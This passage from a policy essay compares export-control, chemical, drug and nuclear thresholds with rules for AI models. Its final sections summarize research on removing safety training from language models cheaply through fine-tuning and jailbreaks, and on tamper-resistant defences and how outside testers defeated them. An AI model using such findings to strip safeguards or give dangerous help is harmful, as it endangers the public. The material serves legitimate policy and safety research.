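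BIS gives serial-number licence keys and digitally signed certificates as examples of activation mechanisms, but its guidance doesn't specify how much effort an attacker must need before a mechanism counts as secure. Similarly, one condition of a release for some internet-connected civil devices is that the user cannot "easily" change the encryption, but the technical notes don't define "easily", though they define two other terms.

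### Cameras that stop working

Thermal cameras form images from heat, which makes them useful to hunters and firefighters as well as soldiers. A Department of Energy list of cameras under entry 6A003.b.4.b includes a $1,499 handheld viewer for spotting animals and a $6,000 camera core that produces 30 images a second.

Notes to the entry in the eCFR exempt several kinds of camera from it. The simplest exemption covers any camera with a maximum frame rate of nine images a second or less. That is enough to find a lost walker in the dark, but anything moving fast looks jerky.

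The release for cameras built into passenger cars has more conditions. The camera must serve only to help the driver, must work only in the vehicle it was made for or in an authorized test facility, and must have an "active mechanism" that stops it from working when someone removes it from the vehicle. For cameras with another type of detector, one release covers models with a limiter that reduces their sensitivity to near-infrared light. The limiter must be designed not to be removed, and the camera must stop working if someone removes it. Another release requires the detector to stop working permanently once it is removed from its camera.

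In these cases, regulators treat a product more lightly if its limit is durable, and the drafters describe durability by what happens when someone tries to defeat the limit. The nine-image release is looser because it refers to a maximum frame rate without specifying how firmly the manufacturer must fix it. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed part of this problem in 2009 by requiring a licence for software that increases the frame rate of certain cameras. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lists a similar control on software specially designed to "enhance or release" the performance of high-speed cameras. Regulators can therefore place fairly few restrictions on the limited product and restrict the tool that removes its limit.

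A release does not remove every restriction either, because some depend on the buyer. Under a separate section of the eCFR, an exporter who knows that a nine-image camera is going to a military user may still need a licence.

High-speed cameras, which scientists use to record very brief events, are the export-controlled product most similar to an AI model with scaffolding. Some are modular, and evaluators rate them at the maximum capability they can reach with the plug-ins available under the manufacturer's specifications. The control list also covers plug-ins that bring a camera up to a controlled level. The evaluator's task is finite because the manufacturer's catalogue lists the plug-ins to check. An equivalent AI rule would count only tools that the developer supplies or documents, so it would miss scaffolding that other people write.

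Training an open-weight model to refuse would not be enough to qualify it for the car-camera release. The developer would have to show that removing the refusals also destroyed the dangerous ability, and that this held over repeated attempts, since anyone who failed could try again with the original file.

### "Specially designed"

A rule based on what an item can do may cover far more than its drafters want. The MTCR annex addresses this by using terms of different breadth. "Capable of" is the broadest and requires only that an item be suitable for a purpose. The annex's example is any military-specification memory circuit, which would be capable of operating in a missile's guidance system. "Designed or modified" requires properties that fit the item for a particular application, though it may have other uses. For example, a titanium-coated pump made for a missile can also move corrosive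 liquids. "Specially designed" is much narrower, because equipment specially designed for a missile has no other function or use.

American regulations define "specially designed" differently, using what export lawyers call catch and release. The definition catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or functions described in a list entry. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. This second rule alone would cover every screw in a listed machine.

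Release paragraphs then exclude many of those parts and programs. One releases ordinary hardware such as screws, washers, springs and wire. Another releases a part if an unlisted product in production already uses one with the same function and performance and an equivalent form and fit. Others depend on the developer's intent, such as use in both listed and unlisted products, or general use with no particular product in mind. An exporter relying on intent needs documents from the time of development, which prevents it from inventing a civilian purpose later to avoid needing a licence.

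These releases would exempt most AI models from a rule that used the term "specially designed". Entry 4D004 in the eCFR, for instance, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". A general-purpose model may write working attack code, but its developer can show that it was built to do many other things. The test works better on tools for modifying a model. A file of weight changes whose only function is to remove refusals would meet even the strict missile definition.

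Catch and release is also useful for drafting. A legislature could define dangerous models broadly and then exclude particular groups on grounds that a developer can document. This would give developers more certainty than the eight unweighted factors in the firearms rule, though the initial definition would still need a threshold and a budget. BIS used this structure in its first attempt to control model weights.

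### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created entry 4E091 for the weights of AI models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, the same threshold that triggered reporting under Executive Order 14110. Exporters would have needed authorization to send those weights to a broad set of countries. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an exception would have let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export the weights to any country not under an arms embargo.

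The operation count includes both initial training and fine-tuning. In the eCFR entry's calculation for a simple network, each training example requires about two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to adjust the parameters, so training *N* parameters on *D* examples takes 6*ND* operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models train on. Developers also had to add the operations used to train and run another unpublished model if its output made up more than a tenth of the training. Otherwise, a developer could have kept the count low by training a small model on a large one's output.

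A company can calculate this figure from its own records. But the figure measures how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do, and it doesn't reflect how hard the model is to modify.

The entry excluded every model whose weights were published. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The second exclusion works as a baseline, because restricting a closed model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an equally capable one.

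BIS also had to decide when a modified version of a published model becomes a new one, a question that Harding and Sharadin regard as a matter of degree. It set a numerical limit, under which a derived model stayed outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a quarter of a reference amount if that was higher. By the same formula, fine-tuning a published model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, roughly a six-millionth of the limit. The limit is a kind of modification budget, but its purpose is to identify substantial retraining. A harmless published model would have stayed uncontrolled even if a modification that took little compute had made it dangerous.

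The entry was never used in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The entry still appears in the online regulations, but after the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, a speaker on ChinaTalk, a technology policy podcast and newsletter, noted that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls.

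### Published models

Published information generally falls outside export control. The MTCR annex, for example, exempts technology that people can obtain and freely pass on. The practical reason is that a licence cannot retrieve information that is already public. In the United States, restricting such information also raises free-speech concerns. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should still include First Amendment protections.

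This exclusion removes the cases that matter most to a standard based on ease of modification. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that an adversary who has a model's weights can modify it for malicious purposes, and publication gives everyone the weights. Under entry 4E091, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer abroad, but the entry would not have applied if the company had published them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticizes the entry for leaving most open-source development outside the controls.

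The entry did have a sensible purpose. A closed model becomes far easier to modify once its weights are copied to someone else's computers, and an export licence is a check at that point. But the entry could not restrain a developer who chose to publish the weights.

Congress or BIS could narrow the exclusion, and encryption provides a precedent. According to a note in the eCFR, encryption software is on the list for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value, so BIS treats it differently from other software, and publishing it does not always free it from the regulations. Congress or BIS could make the same argument about weights, which people mostly run rather than read, though it would probably be challenged in court.

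### Where controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The timing of the assessment therefore matters for a standard based on modification. A regulator who learns after publication that a model can be made dangerous for $2,000 can do very little about that model, though the finding is useful for the next one.

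Regulators could try to control access to computing power. WilmerHale reports that on the day BIS dropped the 2025 rule, the agency also warned companies that they could need a licence to supply advanced chips, or rent out access to them, if they knew the customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This could slow someone who wants to train a large model from scratch. It would do much less to stop someone from modifying an existing one, because a job that takes a six-millionth of the 2025 retraining limit does not need a data centre and would be very hard to notice in one.

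The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the debate may overstate the long-term importance of chip controls and understate that of cloud services, programming interfaces, identity checks and monitoring. These four suit hosted models because each has an operator who can turn a customer away, but a person who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware bypasses them all.

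That leaves the period before publication, when the developer has the only copies and a government could require a test or a licence. Another article in Just Security opposes export controls on open models because developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models valuable. It also objects that such controls do little about misuse at home. An American who downloads a model and removes its refusals in the United States has not exported anything.

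## Steps that remain: how chemical and nuclear rules grade materials

Most ingredients of a chemical weapon, an illegal drug or a nuclear bomb also have lawful uses, so governments have to decide how close to the finished product a material must be before they control it. They can often state that distance more exactly than a firearms examiner can, as a number of production stages, a percentage in a mixture or a number of days. They also have several decades of evidence about how people respond to such legal thresholds.

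### Stages of production in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Countries that join the treaty give up chemical weapons and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check parts of their chemical industry. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check.

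OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* makes a precursor (a chemical used to make another) a candidate for Schedule 1 if it can be used in the "final single technological stage" of producing a toxic chemical already on that schedule, whether that stage happens in a factory or inside the munition. Schedule 2 is for precursors that take part in one of the reactions at the final stage, or that are otherwise important in making certain listed chemicals. Schedule 3 requires only that a precursor be important in production.

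Member states also take lawful use into account. Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with little or no permitted use, and Schedule 2 for those that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, while Schedule 3 chemicals may be everyday industrial products. Member states weigh these considerations rather than apply a formula, so a chemical that is close to a weapon but also very useful may get lighter treatment. A legislature could likewise let an AI model's usefulness affect how strictly it is regulated, without pretending that a useful model is harder to modify.

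A count of stages is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's skill, but it would hide most of the differences that matter between AI models. For example, the imaginary models Alder and Birch are each one round of training away from the threshold, but Birch's round costs 20,000 times as much as Alder's.

The Convention's treatment of by-products fits AI better. Under the definitions published by OPCW, a plant that unavoidably produces a Schedule 1 chemical during permitted work is not a chemical weapons production facility if the chemical makes up no more than 3% of its output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. Dangerous knowledge in a general-purpose model is often a similar by-product of training on a large share of everything ever written. But a percentage would be the wrong measure for AI, because a tiny share of the training data may account for all of the danger.

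The Convention counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, and industry uses it very widely, but it is a chemical weapon when someone holds it for use as a weapon. OPCW notes that it has been used this way in recent years.

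This broad definition makes it tolerable that the lists change slowly. As OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records, member states first amended the schedules in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Using any of them as a weapon was already illegal. AI rules could work the same way, with a list of models that developers must test and a general prohibition on modifying any model for a weapons purpose. But the prohibition would not help a developer decide whether to publish a model, because it depends on the purposes of people who don't have the model yet.

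### Mixtures from which a chemical "cannot be readily recovered"

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) lists chemicals that illegal laboratories use to make drugs, and companies that deal in them must keep records and report certain transactions. Many of these chemicals are also ingredients in paint, flavourings or cough medicine. US law once exempted all mixtures containing listed chemicals, which gave traffickers an unregulated supply, according to DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures* (1998), a proposed rule. Congress reversed the default in a 1993 Act, so a mixture is exempt only if DEA's regulations exempt it. DEA did not finish those regulations until 2003.

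eCFR's *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application* requires a manufacturer to show that the mixture's formulation "cannot be easily used" to make an illegal drug and that the listed chemical in it "cannot be readily recovered". Both conditions are necessary because a trafficker could either use the mixture as it is or separate out the ingredient first. An AI model has the same two weaknesses, since someone could jailbreak it as it is or fine-tune it to recover an ability that refusal training had covered up. A parallel eCFR rule for mixtures containing narcotics has stricter wording, requiring that the narcotic "cannot in practice be removed".

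The regulation on listed chemicals doesn't specify how little time, money or skill recovery must take to count as "ready". The manufacturer submits a written application that gives the product's complete composition, explains how its properties differ from those of the listed chemical, and argues that the product meets both conditions. DEA can ask for more evidence, but the regulation doesn't require the applicant to have tried to extract the chemical, so a persuasive written argument may be enough.

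The exemption applies only to one manufacturer's product, so a competitor with the same formula has to apply separately. A manufacturer who changes the formula must notify DEA at least 30 days before selling the new version. Every applicant must also accept in advance that DEA may end the exemption if it finds evidence of diversion to illegal laboratories. DEA (2023) added nine products to its table of exemptions, which still has fewer than fifty entries, including a baby cough syrup and a dressing for horses' hooves.

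Much of this procedure would suit a developer who claims that a model is hard to make dangerous, for instance because the developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The developer would have to justify this claim for each version and could lose the exemption if someone proved it wrong.

### Concentration limits

DEA first proposed relying on applications alone, in October 1994. It withdrew the proposal two months later, after companies objected that the market had too many mixtures for either side to handle the paperwork. Its 1998 proposal made percentages the main test. The agency considered a verbal description "too subjective" and expected industry and officials to interpret it inconsistently. Judge O'Connor later found a similar problem with the eight factors in the firearms rule.

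The current limits are in eCFR's *Exempt chemical mixtures*. A mixture containing up to 50% benzaldehyde, a common flavouring, is automatically exempt, while the limit for potassium permanganate is 15%. For exports of five common solvents, the limit is 35% for all of them combined, because illegal laboratories can substitute one for another. If *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>5</sub> are the percentages of the five solvents, the mixture is exempt when

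$$c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5 \le 35$$

A paint thinner with 20% acetone and 20% toluene exceeds the limit, though 20% of either solvent alone would not. A modification budget for AI needs a similar rule, since a user can combine fine-tuning with scaffolding, and each may fall within the budget when measured separately.

The percentages only approximate how easily someone could use or recover the chemical, so the regulation makes exceptions. Finished paints are exempt even above the limits, because pigments and other ingredients make them a poor source of the chemical. Several drug precursors, however, are not exempt at any concentration.

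Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying certain explosives precursors above a set concentration. The limit for hydrogen peroxide is 12% by weight. A national authority may license a private individual to buy it at up to 35%, and the ban does not cover professional users. A shopkeeper can apply this rule by reading the label and checking who the customer is, without knowing any chemistry.

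A precise limit can still be in the wrong place. In 1998, DEA proposed exempting mixtures only if they contained no more than 2% ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, both ingredients for methamphetamine, because police had seized material at illegal laboratories with concentrations as low as 3 or 4%. The final rule of 2003 set the limit at 5% to reduce the burden on makers of dietary supplements (DEA, 2008). DEA removed the exemption in 2007, three years after the Food and Drug Administration had acted against supplements containing ephedrine. The 5% limit came from a negotiation between enforcement and commerce, and for four years it was above the level at which DEA already knew of misuse.

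### Designer precursors

Traffickers responded to each new control by switching to the closest substitute that was still unregulated. According to the DEA, American methamphetamine makers switched to ephedrine powder in the 1980s, after the government had controlled their previous precursor. When a 1988 law covered the powder, they bought ephedrine tablets, which were exempt as medicines. After Congress closed that gap, they moved to pseudoephedrine and combination tablets. By 1998, about 97% of the country's illegal methamphetamine laboratories used ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, almost all of it from tablets and capsules. The DEA gave this account while arguing for wider powers, but the sequence of laws supports it.

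Suppliers later began to make new chemicals for the purpose, called designer precursors, which are the chemical counterpart of the 80% receiver. A designer precursor is a close relative of a controlled chemical, has little or no legitimate use, and can easily be converted into the controlled chemical in a laboratory. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which decides what goes on the international lists, added designer precursors one or a few at a time in 2014, 2019 and 2020. In March 2024 it listed two whole groups of closely related stimulant precursors, so that suppliers could not just switch to another chemical in the same group.

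American regulators also list families of chemicals. One entry in the eCFR table, for a fentanyl precursor, includes the chemical's salts and several classes of derivative, in any combination, "whenever the existence of such is possible", so it covers compounds that nobody has made yet.

A list of dangerous AI models would have the same weakness as a list of individual chemicals, because anyone can change a few weights in a listed model and publish it under another name. Regulators could list all models derived from the same weights, but this category would be cruder than a chemical family. A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure which related molecules are easy to convert, but two models with the same ancestor may differ greatly in what they can do, and a model with a different ancestor may be just as easy to make dangerous.

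### Conversion time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grades each form of nuclear material by how long it would take to turn it into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA calls this the "conversion time" in the 2022 edition of its glossary. It also checks that countries with peaceful nuclear programmes are not diverting material to weapons, and calls this work "safeguards", a term unrelated to safeguards on AI models. The detection goals in the table are from the 2001 edition of the glossary.

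| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 and uranium-233; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

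If a country could turn diverted fuel into bomb components within two months, an annual inspection might discover the loss ten months too late. The IAEA therefore set detection times that roughly matched conversion times, and used them to decide how often to inspect. The match is loose for the most dangerous materials. A country that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the components in ten days, almost three weeks before the one-month detection goal.

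The IAEA's estimates of conversion time assume a very well-prepared country, where all the necessary facilities exist, engineers have tested the processes with substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready. The estimates exclude time for transport and final assembly. They also depend on a threshold that the IAEA calls a significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A standard for AI models would also need a reference actor and a threshold, but the IAEA has written its assumptions down.

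For years, the agency's inspection criteria applied these assumptions to every country, reasoning that nobody could rule out the ability to convert the material. The IAEA has since moved to plans for individual countries. For most of them, its staff list the plausible routes by which the country could obtain a weapon's worth of material, without judging whether it intends to. They then consider six factors, including the country's technical capabilities and how well it cooperates. Someone testing an AI model does much the same when they look for the easiest modification that makes it dangerous.

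Grading by time gives a regulator options between approving and forbidding. An AI regulator could require frequent retesting of a hosted model that a skilled team could make dangerous in a week, and less frequent retesting of one that would take a year. Retesting would have to become more frequent as modification methods improved, because conversion times for models are likely to fall much faster than those for plutonium.

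### Tampering tests for painkillers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further than DEA by asking manufacturers to try to defeat their own protections. Many opioid painkillers release their dose slowly, and some people crush or dissolve the tablets to get the full dose at once. In response, manufacturers have made tablets that resist crushing or contain a second drug that blocks the opioid's effect if someone tampers with them. Under FDA's non-binding guidance, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), such a design has to "meaningfully deter abuse" but need not prevent it.

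The programme has four stages. Laboratory staff first try to defeat the design with simple and then more sophisticated methods, and measure how much effort this takes. FDA suggests that asking people who abuse opioids how they would do it may help. In the second stage, researchers measure how quickly the tampered drug reaches volunteers' bloodstreams. In the third, they give it to experienced recreational users, who rate how much they like the effect. Both of these stages use the tampering methods that released the most drug in the laboratory. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer studies whether abuse has fallen.

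Before the main comparison, researchers generally check that the recreational users can tell an ordinary opioid from a placebo. If they couldn't, almost any protective design would seem to work. Tests of AI safeguards can go wrong in the same way when the testers couldn't get dangerous help even from an unprotected model.

FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid Drug Products* (2017) arranges laboratory tests in tiers of increasingly complex, difficult or laborious tampering. A generic version must be "no less abuse deterrent" than the original. Testers look for the most effective attack on each product separately before comparing the two, because the best attack on one may not be the best on the other. The lowest tier at which a product fails gives a rough measure of cost to threshold without converting skill and time into dollars.

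FDA compares each new product's deterrence with that of products already on the market, rather than with a fixed threshold, so the standard should rise as designs improve. If users learn to defeat a design, FDA may require the manufacturer to change what the label claims. The label describes the laboratory tests only in general terms, to avoid giving readers a "road map" for defeating the product. Evaluators who publish results about AI safeguards face a similar tradeoff, because the details that support their findings can also help people defeat the safeguards.

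The best-known test of such a design outside the laboratory began in August 2010, when Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012, *New England Journal of Medicine*) surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% 21 months later. But among interviewees who had abused both versions, about a quarter had found a way to defeat the new one, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) later found that heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the change.

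People in treatment are not typical of all users, and heroin was spreading for other reasons too. Still, the new tablet seems to have worked as intended, while many of the people it was meant to protect moved to something more dangerous. FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to consider whether deterring one route of abuse will push users towards a riskier one. The risk that users will switch is another reason to include competing models in the baseline for AI models.

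The guidance also states that no design had yet proved successful against the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact tablets. Similarly, a model that nobody can modify may still give dangerous help as released.

### Quantities and copies

All of these controls depend on materials being limited in quantity. A country that diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium has 8 kilograms less in its declared stores, and an inspector can weigh what is left. A drug laboratory that uses up a barrel of precursor has to buy another, which may leave a second entry in a seller's records. But copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. An inventory of the developer's servers would show nothing missing, so the only evidence of a theft might be a record of the transfer.

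The quantity of a chemical can also indicate what it is for. A laboratory that needs a few grams of a toxic chemical for research but keeps several tonnes will have to explain the excess to inspectors. The number of copies of a model's weights does not indicate purpose in this way, because one copy is enough for either medical research or a weapons programme.

The difference matters most when a regulator reverses a decision. If the DEA ends an exemption for a product, the remaining stock will eventually run out. The IAEA can stop monitoring nuclear material once a country has consumed it, or once it is "practicably irrecoverable". Running a model does not use it up, so copies people have already downloaded will not run out in the same way.

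## How cheaply safety training can be removed

A person who wants dangerous help from a model may have to stop it from refusing, teach it something it doesn't know, or both. Experiments suggest that removing refusals often costs a few dollars or less, far below the $2,000 in the invented example of Alder and Birch. Teaching a model missing knowledge takes more work, though far fewer researchers have measured how much.

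### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, during which it learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous collection of text. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer trains the model on harmful requests followed by refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. This doesn't necessarily erase the facts the model would need to answer them.

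O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, which seem to have gone but return after a little further training on a relevant task. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise argue that people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes are often just removing its refusals. The tiny amounts of data involved support this view. A model that answers chemistry questions competently after training on ten examples must already have had that ability, because ten examples are too few to teach it chemistry.

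Jailbreaking a model and removing the refusals from its weights both draw on the same knowledge in the model, but a jailbreaker generally has to get past the refusals again for each new request, while someone who removes them from the weights only has to do it once.

### Costs since 2023

Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023) that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for well under a dollar, could undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened it, though less.

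The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to Meta's largest open-weight chat model at the time, a 70-billion-parameter model. They spent less than $200 and used one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities on two others. Zhan and colleagues soon removed safety training from a hosted model through its developer's fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, however, that a provider can detect such an attempt and withdraw access.

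By July 2024, the price had fallen sharply. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the cost of removing refusals from Llama 3 8B at less than 50 cents, for five minutes on one GPU, and from the 70-billion-parameter version at less than $2.50, for 45 minutes. The smaller model also took half an hour on a free cloud service. According to the same paper, the work took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The eighty-fold fall from $200 to $2.50 is only a rough guide, because both figures are upper limits and they apply to different models. Once the refusals have been removed, a file of less than 100 megabytes can be shared to remove them from other people's copies of the model.

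Since then, the amount of data needed has fallen about as far as it can. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed the refusals from 15 open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters by training each on a single, fairly mild prompt that didn't ask for anything violent or illegal. One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, from a family that OpenAI had tested in deliberately modified form before release. Its compliance rose from 13% to 93% on a test covering 44 categories of harmful request, and Microsoft (2026), the researchers' employer, reports that the effect spread across all the categories. On another test, StrongREJECT, the success rate for harmful requests rose from 0% to 46%, so the size of the change depends heavily on the test. The model's average score on six general tests stayed at about 59%, although its score for following instructions fell from 69% to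 59%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including hosted Gemini and GPT models, using 1,000 harmless examples designed for the purpose. A fine-tuning service that only checks customers' data for harmful content could miss this.

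*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, modifying each in nine ways. It used StrongREJECT to score answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they met harmful requests. The comparison counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one modification produced a score above 0.74. In a smaller experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, so the larger model was no better protected.

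These GPU costs don't include the time and experience of the researchers, who are specialists. Hossain and colleagues also report the best result from 30 or 40 attempts with different settings, and a modification budget would have to include the failed attempts. The largest open-weight models are also much bigger than any of those tested. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as the largest Llama 3 model tested, and would presumably cost more to modify because merely running it takes a lot of expensive hardware. But Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that modified copies of essentially every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release.

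### What a modified model loses

Hossain and colleagues were right to limit the loss of general ability. When they dropped the limit and sought only the highest harmfulness score, one modification cut the MMLU-Pro score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would have made its answers useful. A regulator who measured only compliance would rate this model as more dangerous than a competent one that still refused a few requests.

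The single-prompt results show that less damaging methods exist, but capability losses vary widely among the modified models people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared a small Llama chat model with eight public models related to it. On average, the eight scored 9.5 percentage points lower than the original on general knowledge and reasoning, while the one whose publisher had removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower. That model's safety score had also fallen by only 1.9 points, less than the group's average, so the removal may have had little effect.

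A loss of ability can also look like a loss of safety in tests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the datasets required answers of a single letter or word. Models trained on them began answering the unsafe questions the same way, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Two common ways of scoring safety also gave conflicting results, even when the answers were coherent.

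This criticism weakens the claim that harmless fine-tuning reliably makes models dangerous. In the same experiments, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after training as before. The criticism applies less to the studies of deliberate removal, at least those that checked general ability separately. But none of the compliance scores measures whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

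### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjust the weights so that it would still refuse afterwards. They tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks on biosecurity safeguards, most of which lasted 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). TAR held up better than earlier defences, but its success varied, especially against types of fine-tuning not simulated in training.

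SEAM, a defense that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to arrange a model's weights so that training it on harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else. If SEAM worked perfectly, an attacker could still remove the refusals but would end up with a useless model.

Outside testers have usually found such defences weaker than their inventors did. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defence in outside tests lasted only several hundred. In Hossain and colleagues' own tests, a published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst-case harmfulness score only 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. It also scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, partly because it gave answers in the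 wrong format. Another defence, Booster, did well against a deliberately weak attack, cutting the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR tuned in this experiment still scored 0.82 or higher.

Kuo and colleagues found a more basic weakness in TAR and SEAM. Both are designed to resist fine-tuning, but an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model because it already contains the harmful knowledge. The researchers tried two simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests before and after the more effective attack.

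| Test | No added defence | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before the attack but barely slowed the attacker. TAR did better, but its last figure is doubtful because Kuo and colleagues elsewhere report 77% for what they describe as the same attack. In the table, an attack on a request counts as successful if any of its 96 variants worked. A variant chosen at random got past SEAM on only 4% of the BeaverTails requests, but one chosen after a trial run on other requests got past it on 58%, so a short search gives an attacker most of the benefit of trying all 96. Kuo and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that lowers these success rates by 10 to 20%.

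A developer who claims a model is tamper-resistant should have to specify which attacks it resists. The FDA's advice on painkillers, to look for the most effective attack on each product separately, also applies to models, because a defence can make one attack harder but leave an easier one open.

### Wrong answers as a defence

In *Fool's Gold*, published in August 2026, Russinovich accepts that attackers will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the modified model unreliable. He trained models to behave normally as released but to give fluent, plausible and wrong answers to dangerous questions once someone has removed their refusals. The modified model seems cooperative but can't be trusted, and checking each answer takes the attacker time and money.

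Seven of the eight models he tested met his criteria. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological questions contained a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than those of unprotected models. An AI model did most of the grading, with checks by human experts.

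With its refusals removed and no other defence, gpt-oss-20b made a fatal mistake in 45% of its answers, compared with under 2% for Google's gemma-4-31B. The 93% compliance rate for gpt-oss-20b therefore overstates how much useful help it gives. An ordinary compliance test would also miss the effect of Russinovich's defence, because it would count nearly all the wrong answers as successful attacks. The score *S* reflects danger only if testers check whether the answers are correct as well as whether the model complied.

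The defence can fail in several ways. Russinovich sampled 64 answers to each question and compared them, which let him reconstruct a complete, usable procedure for 8.3% of the test questions on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Giving the modified Qwen3-14B outside material to learn from also weakened the defence, reducing its share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to about 30%. The defence does nothing against jailbreaks, by design, because the released model has to behave normally. It also works only if the developer has never published an unprotected version.

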